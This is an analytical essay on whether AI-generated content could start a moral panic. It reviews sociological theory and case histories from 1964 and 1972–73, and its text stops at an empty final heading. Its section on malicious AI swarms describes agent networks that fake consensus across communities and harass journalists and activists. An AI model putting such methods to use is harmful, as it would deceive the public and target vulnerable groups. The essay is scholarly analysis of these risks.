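# Can AI-generated content start a moral panic? What the history of moral panics suggests

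## What a moral panic is, and what starting one would mean

A moral panic is a spell of widespread concern and hostility toward a supposed threat, out of proportion to the harm the threat does. Sociologists have applied the term to reactions against youth gangs, drugs, comic books, immigrants, child abusers and dangerous dogs. People forgot some of these episodes, but others left behind laws that are still in force. The phrase came out of British sociology at the end of the 1960s. Jock Young, who studied drug users and the police, may have been the first to print it, in 1971. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to fights between teenagers at English seaside resorts, gave it the meaning that scholars still work from.

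Since 2022, almost anyone has been able to use AI to produce persuasive text, pictures and video at very little cost. Whether a person could now use it to start a moral panic on purpose depends a good deal on what counts as a panic and what counts as starting one.

### Cohen's definition and the five marks

In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a "condition, episode, person or group of persons" comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values and interests. It may be new, or it may have existed for years before anyone took much notice. Journalists present it in a stylised, stereotyped form. Editors, bishops, politicians and others take a moral stand against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities find new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. It then fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

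The threat in a moral panic can be real. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen insisted that the label does not deny that the thing exists, but means that people have exaggerated it, compared with either more reliable evidence or more serious problems. In *Moral Panics*, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (2009) give the example of methamphetamine. They accept that the drug is harmful but doubt news reports that trying it brings "instant addiction".

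Three terms recur in this literature. A folk devil is the group, person or animal that people treat as embodying the threat. Cohen called folk devils "visible reminders of what we should not be". A claims-maker, or "moral entrepreneur" in older writing, is anyone who publicly presents something as a problem needing action. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who argued from 1948 that comic books turned American children into delinquents, was a very effective one. Official response is action by police, courts, schools, ministers or legislators that treats the threat as real. In Wertham's case it included Senate hearings in 1954. A similar campaign in Britain ended with a 1955 Act of Parliament against horror comics, although Goode and Ben-Yehuda point out that none of the campaigners had produced systematic evidence that the comics corrupted anyone.

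Cohen's account describes the stages of a moral panic, while Goode and Ben-Yehuda's, first published in 1994, lists five features. Chas Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, calls Cohen's model processual and theirs attributional. A case is easier to check against the list of features.

- Concern: people worry more than before about the conduct of some group, and researchers can look for the change in polls, press coverage and lobbying. Between 1937 and 1950, when a dozen American states passed laws against "sexual psychopaths", parent-teacher associations held mass meetings and school superintendents told staff to watch for men loitering near schoolyards.
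- Hostility: people come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. In Boise, Idaho, in 1955, the day after the local newspaper reported the arrest of three men on homosexual charges involving teenage boys, its editors ran an editorial entitled "Crush the Monster".
- Consensus: a good part of society, though not necessarily all of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame. The British campaign against horror comics brought together churches, women's organisations, trade unions and the Communist Party.
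- Disproportion: the concern exceeds the harm. Early in the twentieth century American newspapers and novelists described a "white slave" traffic in kidnapped farm girls, and Congress passed the Mann Act against it in 1910; according to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody turned up a single case of kidnapping and enforced prostitution while the scare lasted.
- Volatility: the panic comes and goes quickly. Critcher recounts how the American campaign over missing children took off after a murder in 1981, won two federal laws by 1984, and lost ground from 1985, when journalists attacked its claim that 1.5 million children disappeared each year.

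David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen. The reaction has to be a moral one, with some soul-searching, and people have to treat the offending conduct as a symptom of something larger. Garland's example is the reaction to a run of teenage shootings in London in 2007. Alan Duncan, a Conservative spokesman, responded with a list of national failings that included binge drinking, cocaine, children's allergies and poor foreign-language skills, and this kind of leap from a few murders to the state of the nation is typical of moral panics.

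Most of the argument over the concept has been about disproportion. Some critics hold that no scale can measure a public's fear against a drug's harm. Goode (2008), discussing the 1960s alarm over LSD in *moral panics and disproportionality*, replied that the same critics also called the fear of LSD a reasonable response to the danger, a judgment they could not make if fear and harm can't be compared. He suggested some practical signs of disproportion: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that reporters present as typical, and a vocabulary of "plague" and "epidemic". Another test is to compare the reactions to similar threats. Drinking in pregnancy is well established to damage the fetus, yet for years it drew little attention, while the largely mythical "crack baby" drew a great deal.

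Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to show that a claim is exaggerated. Cohen imagined a country in which about 200 people a year won asylum on false grounds. A politician who said that bogus asylum seekers were flooding that country would be exaggerating, whatever one's views on immigration. Garland accepts that researchers can more or less settle such questions of fact, but thinks people will go on disagreeing about how wicked a thing is. He describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to show that alarm about child pornography on the internet was overblown, but after looking into it wrote a book to raise the alarm.

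A fabricated video might draw attention to a real and neglected danger. If the reaction was in proportion to that danger, the video could cause a great deal of concern and hostility, and even lead to a new law, without starting a moral panic.

### Hoaxes, outrages, riots and health scares

Much of the available evidence about false content covers how many people believed a picture, shared a post or turned up in a street. These are different from a moral panic, though they are easy to confuse with one.

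A hoax is a falsehood that somebody invents to fool others. It can succeed without causing a panic, or it can feed a panic that has other sources. In 1980 the *Washington Post* reporter Janet Cooke invented an eight-year-old heroin addict, and Goode cites the story as an example of how readily journalists and the public accept outlandish claims about drugs. But Americans had feared heroin long before her story. Rumours, which may have no author, are similar. In the late 1960s people in the French city of Orléans told one another that Jewish shopkeepers were drugging young women in dress shops and shipping them abroad as prostitutes. The police did not act, and no mainstream institution endorsed the rumour. Goode and Ben-Yehuda still list it among the "sex slave" panics, which seems generous, since by their own account only certain social circles believed such stories.

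Viral outrage is closer to a moral panic. *The digital outcry* (Johnen, Jungblut and Ziegele, 2017) describes online firestorms, which have a high volume of messages, an indignant tone and a hostile climate of opinion. It draws on the concept of moral panic to explain why people join in. But a firestorm targets a brand, a celebrity or a politician for some particular misconduct, whereas a folk devil stands for a type of person. A firestorm can also end without police or legislators taking an interest. A count of angry posts is decent evidence of hostility on one platform but weak evidence of consensus elsewhere.

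A riot is collective violence in one place, over hours or days. The word "panic" can make a moral panic sound like a riot. Cohen regretted that it suggested a frenzied mob, though he kept it. He thought a moral panic could not start without the ordinary institutions of politics, news, policing, the professions and organised religion. The panic in Boise involved no mob. It consisted of editorials, nearly 1,500 interviews by investigators, a curfew for minors, and a string of prison sentences, one of them for life. Riots can also happen without a moral panic, and Cohen described the 1992 riots on housing estates in Bristol, Salford and Burnley as short-lived and self-contained.

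Health scares usually lack a folk devil. In 1976 American officials feared a pandemic of swine flu, and a quarter of the population was vaccinated before the government dropped the programme as unnecessary. Concern was high and, in hindsight, excessive, but there was nobody to hate. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and Cohen left mad cow disease off his list of moral panics because people saw the risk as mainly technical. But a health scare can become a moral one. Much public talk about AIDS quickly came to treat the disease as a judgment on the morals of gay men. Garland observes that scares about threats to life often turn into arguments about how people ought to live.

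### What AI has made cheap

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that people make or substantially alter with AI. Fabrication is old, as Cooke's addict shows, but its cost has fallen sharply since 2022. That year the company Stability AI gave away Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, and OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

The most obvious change AI brings is volume, since a program can write thousands of versions of a story in the time a reporter needs for one. Its output has also quickly become more realistic, going from pictures of people with too many fingers to video with matching speech that many viewers cannot tell from a recording. Tailoring a message to its audience used to take local knowledge and a separate draft for each group, but now the same rumour can mention each reader's own town in the local idiom. One person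 can also run many accounts that look like unconnected strangers who happen to agree. Before 2022, anyone who wanted to do this had to pay people to write the posts.

These are all properties of messages, whereas the five marks of a moral panic describe how much people worry, whom they blame, how far they agree, whether the worry is excessive and how soon it passes. Whether easily produced messages can cause those reactions is an empirical question.

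Panics about AI are different from panics that AI might start. In *Social media and moral panics* (2020), written before generative AI tools reached the public, James Walsh concluded that social media on balance intensify collective alarm, and that they can be its target, facilitator or instrument. Synthetic content can play the same three roles. When people fear that fake videos will ruin elections, synthetic content is the target, and the fear might itself be a moral panic. But that fear doesn't show whether somebody could use fake videos as an instrument to start a panic about immigrants.

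### Three versions of the question

"Can AI start a moral panic?" may mean at least three things. The most modest is whether AI-generated content can add to a panic already under way. Invented stories did this long before AI, so the interesting question is how much AI-generated content adds to the panic's spread, its duration or the harshness of the official response.

Synthetic content might also raise the number of moral panics, even if nobody intends any particular outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that each alarming fabrication has a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing into a moral panic. The chance of at least one panic is then about 1 per cent with a thousand fabrications and about 63 per cent with a hundred thousand. This calculation assumes that each fabrication's chance stays the same however many others there are, which is doubtful because they all compete for public attention.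 Even if the assumption held, no one could tell beforehand which fabrication would start a panic.

The strongest version of the question is whether someone can reliably start a panic, choosing both the folk devil and the moment. Garland distinguishes panics that grow up locally from those that someone engineers for money or politics. He describes producers of acid house, a kind of dance music, doing their utmost to provoke alarm about ecstasy at raves because the outrage was free publicity. His political examples include the Zinoviev letter of the 1920s, a forgery that seemed to show Moscow urging British communists to revolt. Cohen wondered whether campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions of the seaside panic to break through public indifference to torture and massacre. Examples like the forged letter suggest that a planned panic is possible, but we can't tell from them how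 reliably one can be started, because hardly anyone records the attempts that fail.

One would also have to show that the panic would not have happened without the forgery. A panic seems to need about eight conditions, including prior anxiety and room on the public agenda, and a forger who supplies the last one may appear to have caused the whole panic. Causes are hard to identify even when nothing is fake. In November 1995 Leah Betts, an English eighteen-year-old, collapsed after taking ecstasy and later died. Her story made panic headlines by the next day, and some years later Cohen could write only that this happened "for reasons not altogether clear".

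## Theories of what a panic needs

Most theorists of moral panics have worked backwards from past panics, and they disagree about who drives them. None has drawn up a complete list of what a panic requires, but nearly all name some conditions that must exist first. Anyone who wanted to start a panic with synthetic content would have to find those conditions already present or create them.

### From incident to reaction

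Cohen took the outline of his model from research on natural disasters. Sociologists who studied floods and tornadoes had divided a disaster into phases, which Cohen condensed to four: warning, impact, inventory and reaction. During the inventory, survivors piece together a first picture of what has hit them. After a seaside fight, most people get that picture from journalists, who distort it in Cohen's account. As Critcher sets out, they exaggerate what happened and who took part, predict dire consequences if nobody acts, and turn a name into a symbol, so that the word "Mod" alone signifies a threat. Cohen didn't think this required a conspiracy, since ordinary newsgathering already favours stories about people who disturb the social order.

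Claims-makers then campaign against the menace. Police, magistrates and politicians, whom Cohen called the control culture, look for further signs of it, spread the concern from one town to the whole country and propose tougher powers. They do this in the name of the public, which may be less alarmed than they are. Some of the people Cohen questioned complained that the press had over-reported the clashes, and others had gone to the beach to watch for fun.

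Cohen thought an incident does little by itself. He drew on Neil Smelser, a sociologist of crowds, who held that a fight will not set off a race riot unless people already regard the situation as explosive. In 2002, looking back on thirty years of panics, Cohen wrote that the successful ones find "points of resonance with wider anxieties". He also thought a full panic needs an extreme or especially dramatic case to get going. Bullying, for example, is common, and adults usually treat it as normal until a child is badly hurt or dies.

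The number of cases seems to matter less. In the late 1990s, when school shootings in the United States were still rare, reporters were already calling each one an all-too-familiar story. In Cohen's view, the coverage moved toward panic when people stopped asking how this could happen in such a place and began to think it could happen anywhere. He dates this shift to the Columbine massacre of April 1999. If he is right, AI's ability to write thousands of alarming stories is less useful for starting a panic than it looks.

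### A suitable enemy and a suitable victim

Cohen identified three further requirements for a panic: a suitable enemy, a suitable victim and the right kind of consensus. He drew them from the Stephen Lawrence case, which never quite became a panic. In April 1993 a group of white youths stabbed Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old, to death at a bus stop in south London. The police failed to bring the known suspects to trial. After six years of campaigning by his parents and others, a judicial inquiry blamed incompetence, poor leadership and "institutional racism" in the police. The case had a dreadful crime, an official report in strongly moral language and enormous publicity, but Cohen thought it lacked all three requirements.

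For Cohen, a suitable enemy is a soft target with little power and, preferably, no access to the media. By 1999 public attention had moved from Stephen Lawrence's killers to the police, who could deny or sidestep the charge and had the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* to defend them. A suitable victim is someone readers can imagine being themselves or their child, and Cohen judged that the British public did not see a young Black man from the inner city that way. A panic also needs a consensus that the wrong is part of the wider society, or soon will be unless somebody acts. The newspapers that attacked the Macpherson report insisted that only a few individual officers were to blame.

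The murder of two-year-old James Bulger, two months before Lawrence's, had all three. Two ten-year-old boys led him away from a shopping centre near Liverpool and killed him. Such murders were extremely rare and were not increasing, but people immediately took the case as a sign of everything that had gone wrong in Britain, from absent fathers to violent television. When the trial judge wondered aloud whether violent films were part of the explanation, newspapers reported that the father of one of the boys had recently rented *Child's Play 3*, and the *Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later a senior police officer revealed that checks on the family homes and rental records showed that nobody had watched it. A falsehood gave the panic one of its targets, but the murder was real and the public was already horrified by it.

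After a panic, it is easy to conclude that whoever became a folk devil must have been "suitable". Scholars have disagreed about whether bankers, whom many people blamed for the 2008 crash, are suitable. David, Rohloff and colleagues report in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Cohen thinks corporate criminals have joined the usual villains, while Critcher thinks bankers are too much a part of the established order to be folk devils for long. A fair test of suitability would have to use facts from before the panic, such as whether the group had powerful friends.

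### Deviancy amplification

The best-known account of how a panic feeds itself is a loop that the criminologist Leslie Wilkins described in 1964. Cohen used it to explain the panic over the Mods and Rockers.

1. A group does something slightly deviant, which may be no more than dressing oddly.
2. Other people decide that this deserves attention and punish it.
3. The punishment cuts the group off from conventional society.
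4. Its members come to see themselves as more deviant and band together with others in the same position.
5. They break more rules, which brings more punishment, and the loop begins again.

The loop depends on how people get their information. In a large, segregated city, most people never meet the deviants they condemn, so they react to a stereotype they learned second-hand. Even if the stereotype is wrong, it can lead to real punishment, which can make the stereotype more accurate.

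None of this has to happen. Wilkins didn't explain why one step should lead to the next, and Cohen stressed that a person may ignore a label or only pretend to accept it. Critcher notes that it was difficult to show that Mods and Rockers had begun to see themselves as the warring factions newspapers described. By 2002 Cohen considered the link between moral panics and folk devils the weakest part of his book. Garland adds that a panic can also stop or change the conduct it targets, and that some groups, including gay men, responded to hostility by organising politically.

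A second kind of amplification can occur even if the folk devil doesn't change. Walsh describes how police who watch a group more closely find more offences, which confirm the stereotype and justify a further crackdown. An invented incident could also start this process, because officers who search members of a real group accused of a fictitious crime will probably find some offences.

### Who starts a panic, and out of what

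Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare three explanations of where panics come from. In the grassroots explanation, many people are already anxious about a real or imagined threat, and the panic expresses that anxiety. In the elite-engineered explanation, a powerful group knowingly exaggerates a danger to distract people from problems that it cannot or will not solve. In interest group theory, panics are started by professional associations, churches, police forces and campaigning organisations, which belong to the middle ranks of power and status, where people feel moral issues most acutely. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that elites are marginal and that the most effective panics combine grassroots feeling with middle-class agitation.

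If so, elites do not usually engineer panics, and a forger would have little to work with unless popular feeling or an established campaign already existed. But scholars disagree about the role of elites. According to David and colleagues, Critcher would reserve the term for cases in which elites strengthen their own rules by scapegoating outsiders, whereas Cohen accepts that some panics challenge the powerful. *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and his colleagues, describes how elites can shape a panic without anyone plotting or lying. Journalists rely on police, judges and ministers for their news and translate what these officials say into popular language. They then present their own reaction back to the officials as public opinion, so each side hears its own view confirmed by the other.

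Garland lists four conditions that help a panic along: sensationalist mass media, the discovery of some new or unreported kind of deviance, outsider groups whom people can cast as folk devils, and an audience that is already "primed". He notes that mass media can't be strictly necessary, because historians have found moral panics in the mid-nineteenth century and earlier, and perhaps any effective channel of collective communication is enough. Researchers usually identify threats to established hierarchies and ways of life as the deeper causes. Garland, who finds a good deal of Freud in the concept, thinks people project their own guilt and ambivalence onto the folk devil. He suggests that the fury against paedophiles comes partly from parents' unease about neglecting their children and partly from a culture that sexualises the young.

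Moral panics may grow out of background anxiety, but this is hard to check. Garland himself reports an objection by the criminologist Paul Rock that writers on moral panics often fail to show that the anxiety existed, or that the anxiety, rather than the deviant behaviour, caused the outcry. An analyst who starts from a panic can always find some social change in the preceding decade to explain it.

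### The eight conditions

The following list combines conditions from these writers' accounts. Each of the eight has a basis in at least one account, but no writer sets out all of them, and the wording and tests are new. In the list, Cohen's suitable victim is part of the triggering event rather than a separate condition.

- Prior anxiety: the public already worries about the group, or about something it can be made to stand for. This comes from Garland's primed audience and Cohen's remark about resonance. Because of Rock's objection, the evidence has to date from before the panic, in the form of polls, complaints or earlier news coverage.
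- A suitable folk devil: Cohen's soft target and Garland's outsider group. The test is whether, at the outset, the accused had spokespeople whom national newspapers quoted, or allies in positions of power. A group with neither is suitable.
- A triggering event: Cohen's dramatic case. Early coverage should keep returning to one incident, real or invented, that has a date, a place and preferably a victim with whom the audience can identify.
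- A supply of vivid stories: one incident soon goes stale, and Cohen's inventory phase depends on reporters finding more. The test is whether new cases keep appearing under the same label in the following weeks, including minor ones that would not have made the news before.
- Claims-makers with standing: Cohen's editors, bishops and accredited experts, and the interest groups in Goode and Ben-Yehuda. To meet this condition, people or organisations whom journalists already treated as authorities must publicly demand action.
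- Official response: Cohen's control culture, which also drives Wilkins's loop. The evidence would be a dated arrest, police circular, court ruling, ministerial statement or bill that treats the threat as real. A prompt denial by the police counts against it.
- Apparent consensus: Cohen and Goode and Ben-Yehuda all require some agreement, and Hall's group explained how officials and journalists can produce the look of it. Newspapers and parties that usually quarrel should be taking the same line, with little reporting of dissent. The word "apparent" matters because people respond to the agreement they perceive, whatever a pollster would find.
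- Room on the public agenda: Cohen observed that journalists first select which deviant events are news and then which of those could feed a panic. That implies competition for space, though he did not call it a condition, so this entry has the thinnest support. The test is whether a war, an election or another scandal was crowding the news at the time. Counting stories about the panic itself would be circular.

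A weakness of the list is that official response and apparent consensus are partly causes of a panic and partly the panic itself, so their timing matters. An arrest or a minister's speech in the first days may help create the alarm, but a law passed a year later can only result from it.

Even a case that met all eight conditions might not be a panic. In *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, Hier (2002) discusses the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's complaint that researchers use press coverage and legislation as stand-ins for public concern. Activity by journalists and legislators doesn't prove that the general public is worried. Hier has doubts about Ungar's critique as a whole but concedes that researchers do rely on these stand-ins. Protests, boycotts or vigilante groups would be more direct evidence. Concern and hostility, two of the five marks of a panic, therefore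 need to be checked separately from the conditions that are supposed to produce them.

### Can folk devils answer back?

In the 1990s the dispute turned to whether apparent consensus was still possible. McRobbie and Thornton (1995), in *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, argued that the older studies had assumed a unified press and a uniform public reaction, which Britain no longer had. The number of consumer magazines had risen by 73 per cent in the 1980s, and about thirty titles defended young people. Gay readers had several papers, and homeless people had the *Big Issue*. Pressure groups had also learned to answer accusations immediately. When Conservative politicians attacked single mothers, Sue Slipman of the National Council for One Parent Families replied in the media almost weekly for months. John Major's "Back to Basics" campaign then backfired, as journalists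 used it to investigate the sex lives of Conservative MPs.

Cohen describes the reaction to single mothers in those years as a "kind of subdued moral panic", which fits this argument, although nobody measured how much Slipman did to subdue it. McRobbie and Thornton also concede that the new outlets did not serve everyone. Publishers took little interest in the poorest readers because they could not make money from them. Folk devils can answer back if they have an organisation or an audience that advertisers want to reach, so a planner could still target groups that have neither.

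Garland took his example of the acid house producers from McRobbie and Thornton, who give a fuller account. In January 1988 London Records released an album whose sleeve notes predicted that the sound would be among the most controversial of the year. The music press called a moral panic "inevitable" and ran exposés of drug use in clubs. By the end of August some magazines were wondering why the tabloids were ignoring the story. The tabloids took it up in September, during the "silly season" when news is scarce. The government, the opposition and the police avoided the subject for as long as they could. The promoters got their panic only after eight months, with actual drug use in clubs, friendly magazines and a gap in the news, and they did not choose its timing.

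McRobbie and Thornton went further, writing that moral panics "are constructed on a daily basis". Cohen replied that this could not be quite right, because the Bulger murder was neither a daily event nor a familiar story. He also regarded a permanent panic as a contradiction in terms, since panics burn themselves out. Garland takes a middle position, arguing that the targets of moral campaigns now often have the means to resist, so a panic may turn into a culture war between groups of comparable strength. His examples include gay marriage and wearing the hijab in schools. A culture war can be nastier and last longer than a panic, but it lacks a panic's consensus.

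### Walsh's reply

All of this came before social media. Walsh thinks platforms make panics more frequent and more severe, although giving almost everyone an outlet might seem to strengthen the earlier argument. He argues that algorithms reward posts that arouse fear and anger about outsiders, while users see mostly what agrees with them. He also describes three newer ways of producing a panic.

The simplest method is participation from below, in which ordinary users expose and punish a wrongdoer without waiting for the press or the church. The target may face harassment, job loss or death threats. In what Walsh calls attention hacking, small, energetic groups use fake accounts, automated accounts (bots) and hijacked hashtags to make a marginal message look popular. Some fake accounts pose as scientists or journalists. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, according to early research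 that Walsh cites, a network of fake and automated accounts promoted the hashtag #arsonemergency and blamed the fires on arsonists, environmentalists or Islamic State fighters. Campaigners can also use personal data to tailor messages to their recipients. Walsh reports an estimate that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign distributed more than six million distinct online advertisements.

Walsh calls his article exploratory and its scheme a heuristic, and says that gauging the precise effects of social media would take more rigorous work. He has no count of panics before and after, which he would need to show that they have become more frequent. One of his main examples also now looks weaker. He presents the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", as having incited considerable outcry during the 2016 American election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and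 colleagues, 2025) cites later research on the agency's Twitter operation, which found that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That research did not measure fear of any folk devil, but it does show that a large, active campaign can still reach few people.

Some of Walsh's mechanisms also conflict with one another. As he says, users can sustain a small crusade without broad public support, but such a crusade lacks consensus. Targeted advertising has a similar problem, because six million versions of a message can alarm six million people about different things, and a folk devil has to be the same for nearly everybody.

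### Counterfeit consensus

AI might remove that difficulty by making separate audiences appear to agree. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a common aim. The agents vary what they say and how they say it, adjust to people's reactions in real time, and can operate on several platforms with little human supervision. Older botnets were fairly easy to detect because they mostly repeated the same text on a schedule.

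This group worries most about "synthetic consensus". Agents join communities that have little contact with one another and introduce the same claim into each. They also like one another's posts, which inflates the visible counts of shares and likes. A reader then finds that apparently unconnected people, some of them from the opposing political camp, have reached the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people take their opinions from their peers more than from evidence, and that agreement among many people is informative only if they judged independently. A thousand personas run by one operator are no better evidence than a single opinion, but a reader can't tell that one operator runs them. The people they persuade then pass the claim on, so real people begin to spread it too.

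Among the eight conditions, this argument is most relevant to apparent consensus. It is also relevant to the supply of vivid stories, since agents can keep producing new ones and drop those that fail. It may affect the folk devil too, because the people who would defend one are often journalists, academics and activists, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass these groups until they withdraw from public life. Over a long period, agents that settle into a community might create some of the prior anxiety, though this is the most speculative possibility.

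Claims-makers with standing are harder to fake. The paper mentions deepfakes of invented civic leaders, but it also predicts that when feeds fill with AI-written posts, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Real bishops and newspapers would then have more influence. A swarm also can't arrest anyone or give a story the whole front page. To reach the authorities, it would need something like the circle that Hall's group described, with journalists mistaking synthetic posts for public opinion and reporting them to ministers as such. It is plausible that journalists would make this mistake, since Walsh notes that accounts linked to Russian operatives and the American far right have goaded journalists and politicians into endorsing their material.

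Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, concludes that the components of such swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes them from coordinated synthetic personas, which have separate identities but still take most of their direction from human operators. The distinction may not matter much for starting a single panic. A reader who sees fifty apparent neighbours agreeing cannot tell whether a person or a program is directing them, and a panic only has to last a few weeks, unlike a campaign to change a culture.

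## Case histories: seaside youths, mugging and satanic abuse

Theorists drew their accounts of moral panic from a small number of well-documented episodes, including the alarm over Mods and Rockers in 1964, the British mugging scare of 1972–73, and the belief in satanic child abuse that spread through the United States and Britain in the 1980s. All three happened before anyone could produce stories cheaply, so they give some idea of what used to set off a panic, who spoke about it, what officials did, and how much content it needed.

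### Mods and Rockers, 1964

The Easter weekend of 1964 was wet, and its Sunday was the coldest for eighty years. In Clacton, a small resort on the Essex coast, shopkeepers had few customers and teenagers had little to do. Some of the teenagers scuffled and threw stones. Others roared up and down on motorbikes and scooters, broke windows or wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report on the events. The *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups", and the *Daily Mirror* headline was "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests".

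Cohen went to some of the later bank-holiday weekends, interviewed people there, and compared national reports with the local press and the court cases. Of the 97 people whom police arrested at Clacton, 24 faced charges, and only about a tenth of the offenders had done anything violent. One charge concerned an ice cream, obtained on credit by fraud and worth sevenpence. For the first four events, local newspapers carried these figures, with the damage estimated by the local authorities:

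| Resort | Holiday in 1964 | Estimated damage | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clacton | Easter | £513 | 97 |
| Brighton | Whitsun | £400 | 76 |
| Margate | Whitsun | £250 | 64 |
| Bournemouth | Whitsun | £100 | 56 |

Damage at the four resorts came to £1,263 in total, a little over two years' wages for one of the young people whom researchers questioned at Margate, who took home £11 a week on average. Court figures miss some vandalism, and there were two stabbings at Margate, so the harm was real. But a *Daily Express* reporter wrote that boys had "smeared the traditional postcard scene with blood and violence", when the recorded violence at Margate that weekend, apart from the stabbings, was little more than a man being dropped on to a flower bed. The resort's deputy publicity manager said that fifty deckchairs had been broken, not many more than on an ordinary bank holiday.

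Reporters also described ruined trade. The Brighton *Evening Argus* blamed the "Wild Ones" for a fall of 8,000 in deckchair hire compared with the previous Whitsun. But the temperature had dropped by 14°F, it had rained the night before, and the miniature railway had carried 2,000 more people than the year before. At Hastings that August, after much frightening publicity, the number of visitors arriving by train rose by 6,000.

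The press took a little time to name the folk devils as Mods and Rockers. Mods wore smart clothes and rode scooters, while Rockers wore leather and rode motorbikes. According to Turner (2024), the Easter reports lumped all the teenagers together, and the press began to describe two rival groups only at Whitsun. That account is slightly too neat, because the *Daily Telegraph* printed an interview with a supposed Rocker two days after Easter Sunday. But Cohen agrees with Turner's main point. He writes that the rivalry between Londoners and locals was more important at Clacton, and that the split between Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity.

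After each weekend, reports of the fighting gave way to reports of the police and court response. At Margate, the chairman of the magistrates called the defendants "sawdust Caesars". One boy there said he would pay his £75 fine by cheque. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account, but people kept telling the story as proof that the troublemakers were rich, and somebody repeated it to Cohen at a magistrates' conference four years later. Most of the charges, at Clacton and afterwards, were for obstructing the police or using threatening behaviour. Such offences happen or get noticed mainly when police are present, so more police probably meant more arrests and therefore more news. In August 1964 the Royal Air Force flew police reinforcements to Hastings, and that summer Parliament passed a Malicious Damage Act with stiffer penalties for vandalism.

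Nearly every report also included a prediction of more trouble, and reporters went to the next resort to see whether it came. When nothing happened, they wrote about that. At Whitsun 1966 the *Daily Mirror* reported that a special patrol in Clacton had used its new walkie-talkies only to help two lost little boys.

Coverage was modest by present standards, with a few days of prominent stories after each bank holiday over about two years. It was also formulaic. Cohen recalls *The Tin Men*, a comic novel by Michael Frayn in which researchers try to show that a computer could write a newspaper, since stories such as "Child Told Dress Unsuitable by Teacher" have a fixed plot and only three variables. Cohen thought that anyone who had studied the coverage of Mods and Rockers could have predicted what reporters would write about skinheads or football hooligans. If so, AI would have saved the newspapers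 some labour, but they could already produce such stories without it.

The panic needed a time when there was little other news. Similar fights had been happening for years. In 1958, police at Southend had to call for outside help when rival groups fought on the pier, and some disturbances in Blackpool and Whitley Bay were worse than the early Mods and Rockers episodes. Cohen attributes the prominence of Clacton partly to an unusually dull weekend for news.

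### Mugging, 1972 to 1973

On 15 August 1972 Arthur Hills, an elderly widower, was stabbed to death near Waterloo Station in London as he returned from the theatre. The motive seems to have been robbery. A police officer who had just come back from a study visit to the United States called it "a mugging gone wrong", and newspapers printed the phrase two days later. The *Daily Mirror* headline described mugging as a "frightening new strain of crime".

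Hall, Critcher and colleagues (1978), in *Policing the Crisis*, followed the story for the next thirteen months and concluded that only the label was new. In December 1968 four youths had kicked a Conservative MP in the face in Hyde Park and taken his watch and £9, and nobody called it a mugging. Victorian Londoners had feared "garrotters", who choked their victims in the street. In 1863 a magazine writer wrote that "the public dread has almost become a panic", and Parliament brought in flogging for the offence after the outbreak had begun to subside.

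A short lull followed the killing, and coverage then peaked between late September and early November. That peak was set off and sustained by a series of "exemplary" sentences, which judges justified as a deterrent to others. Three years in prison became normal for young people, even teenagers, who had robbed with some force. Leader writers debated whether this was fair, but all ended up supporting the judges.

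Other officials followed. London police began a campaign to clean up the royal parks, and councils sent out patrols with radios and guard dogs. The new Chief Inspector of Constabulary called mugging his "highest priority". Robert Carr, the Home Secretary, asked every chief constable in England and Wales for figures on recent muggings. Because mugging was not a crime in law, he had to define it. His definition covered robberies in which two or more youths attacked someone walking alone in the open, so it excluded muggers who acted alone. The Duke of Edinburgh told a meeting of doctors that mugging was a disease of the community. In November, a *Daily Mail* poll found that 90 per cent of those interviewed wanted tougher punishments, although punishments had already become much tougher.

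Coverage fell over the winter and revived in March 1973, when many newspapers reported that muggings in London had risen by 129 per cent in four years. On 19 March a court sentenced three boys of mixed ethnic background for robbing and badly injuring a man in Handsworth, Birmingham. One received twenty years and the others ten. Black community leaders complained that the special squads were harassing young black people. In July and August there was only one report of a mugging, and on 1 October a newspaper called fraud the country's biggest crime problem.

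Hall and colleagues argued that this sequence was part of a political crisis in Britain, in which governments could no longer count on popular consent. In their account, the image of the mugger, which joined race, crime and youth, gave people a way to talk about a country that seemed to be falling apart and prepared them for a harsher state. The chronology supports part of this, since judges and police were prominent from the beginning and their actions produced much of the news. The claim about a wider crisis is harder to check, because nearly any alarm about crime in those years could count as a symptom of it.

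The mugging case also casts doubt on one of the eight conditions, room on the public agenda. That condition fits the dull Easter of 1964 very well, but mugging received its heaviest coverage in the autumn of 1972, when there was plenty of other major news. Palestinian gunmen had killed Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in early September, and thousands of Asians expelled from Uganda were arriving in Britain.

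### The argument over proportion

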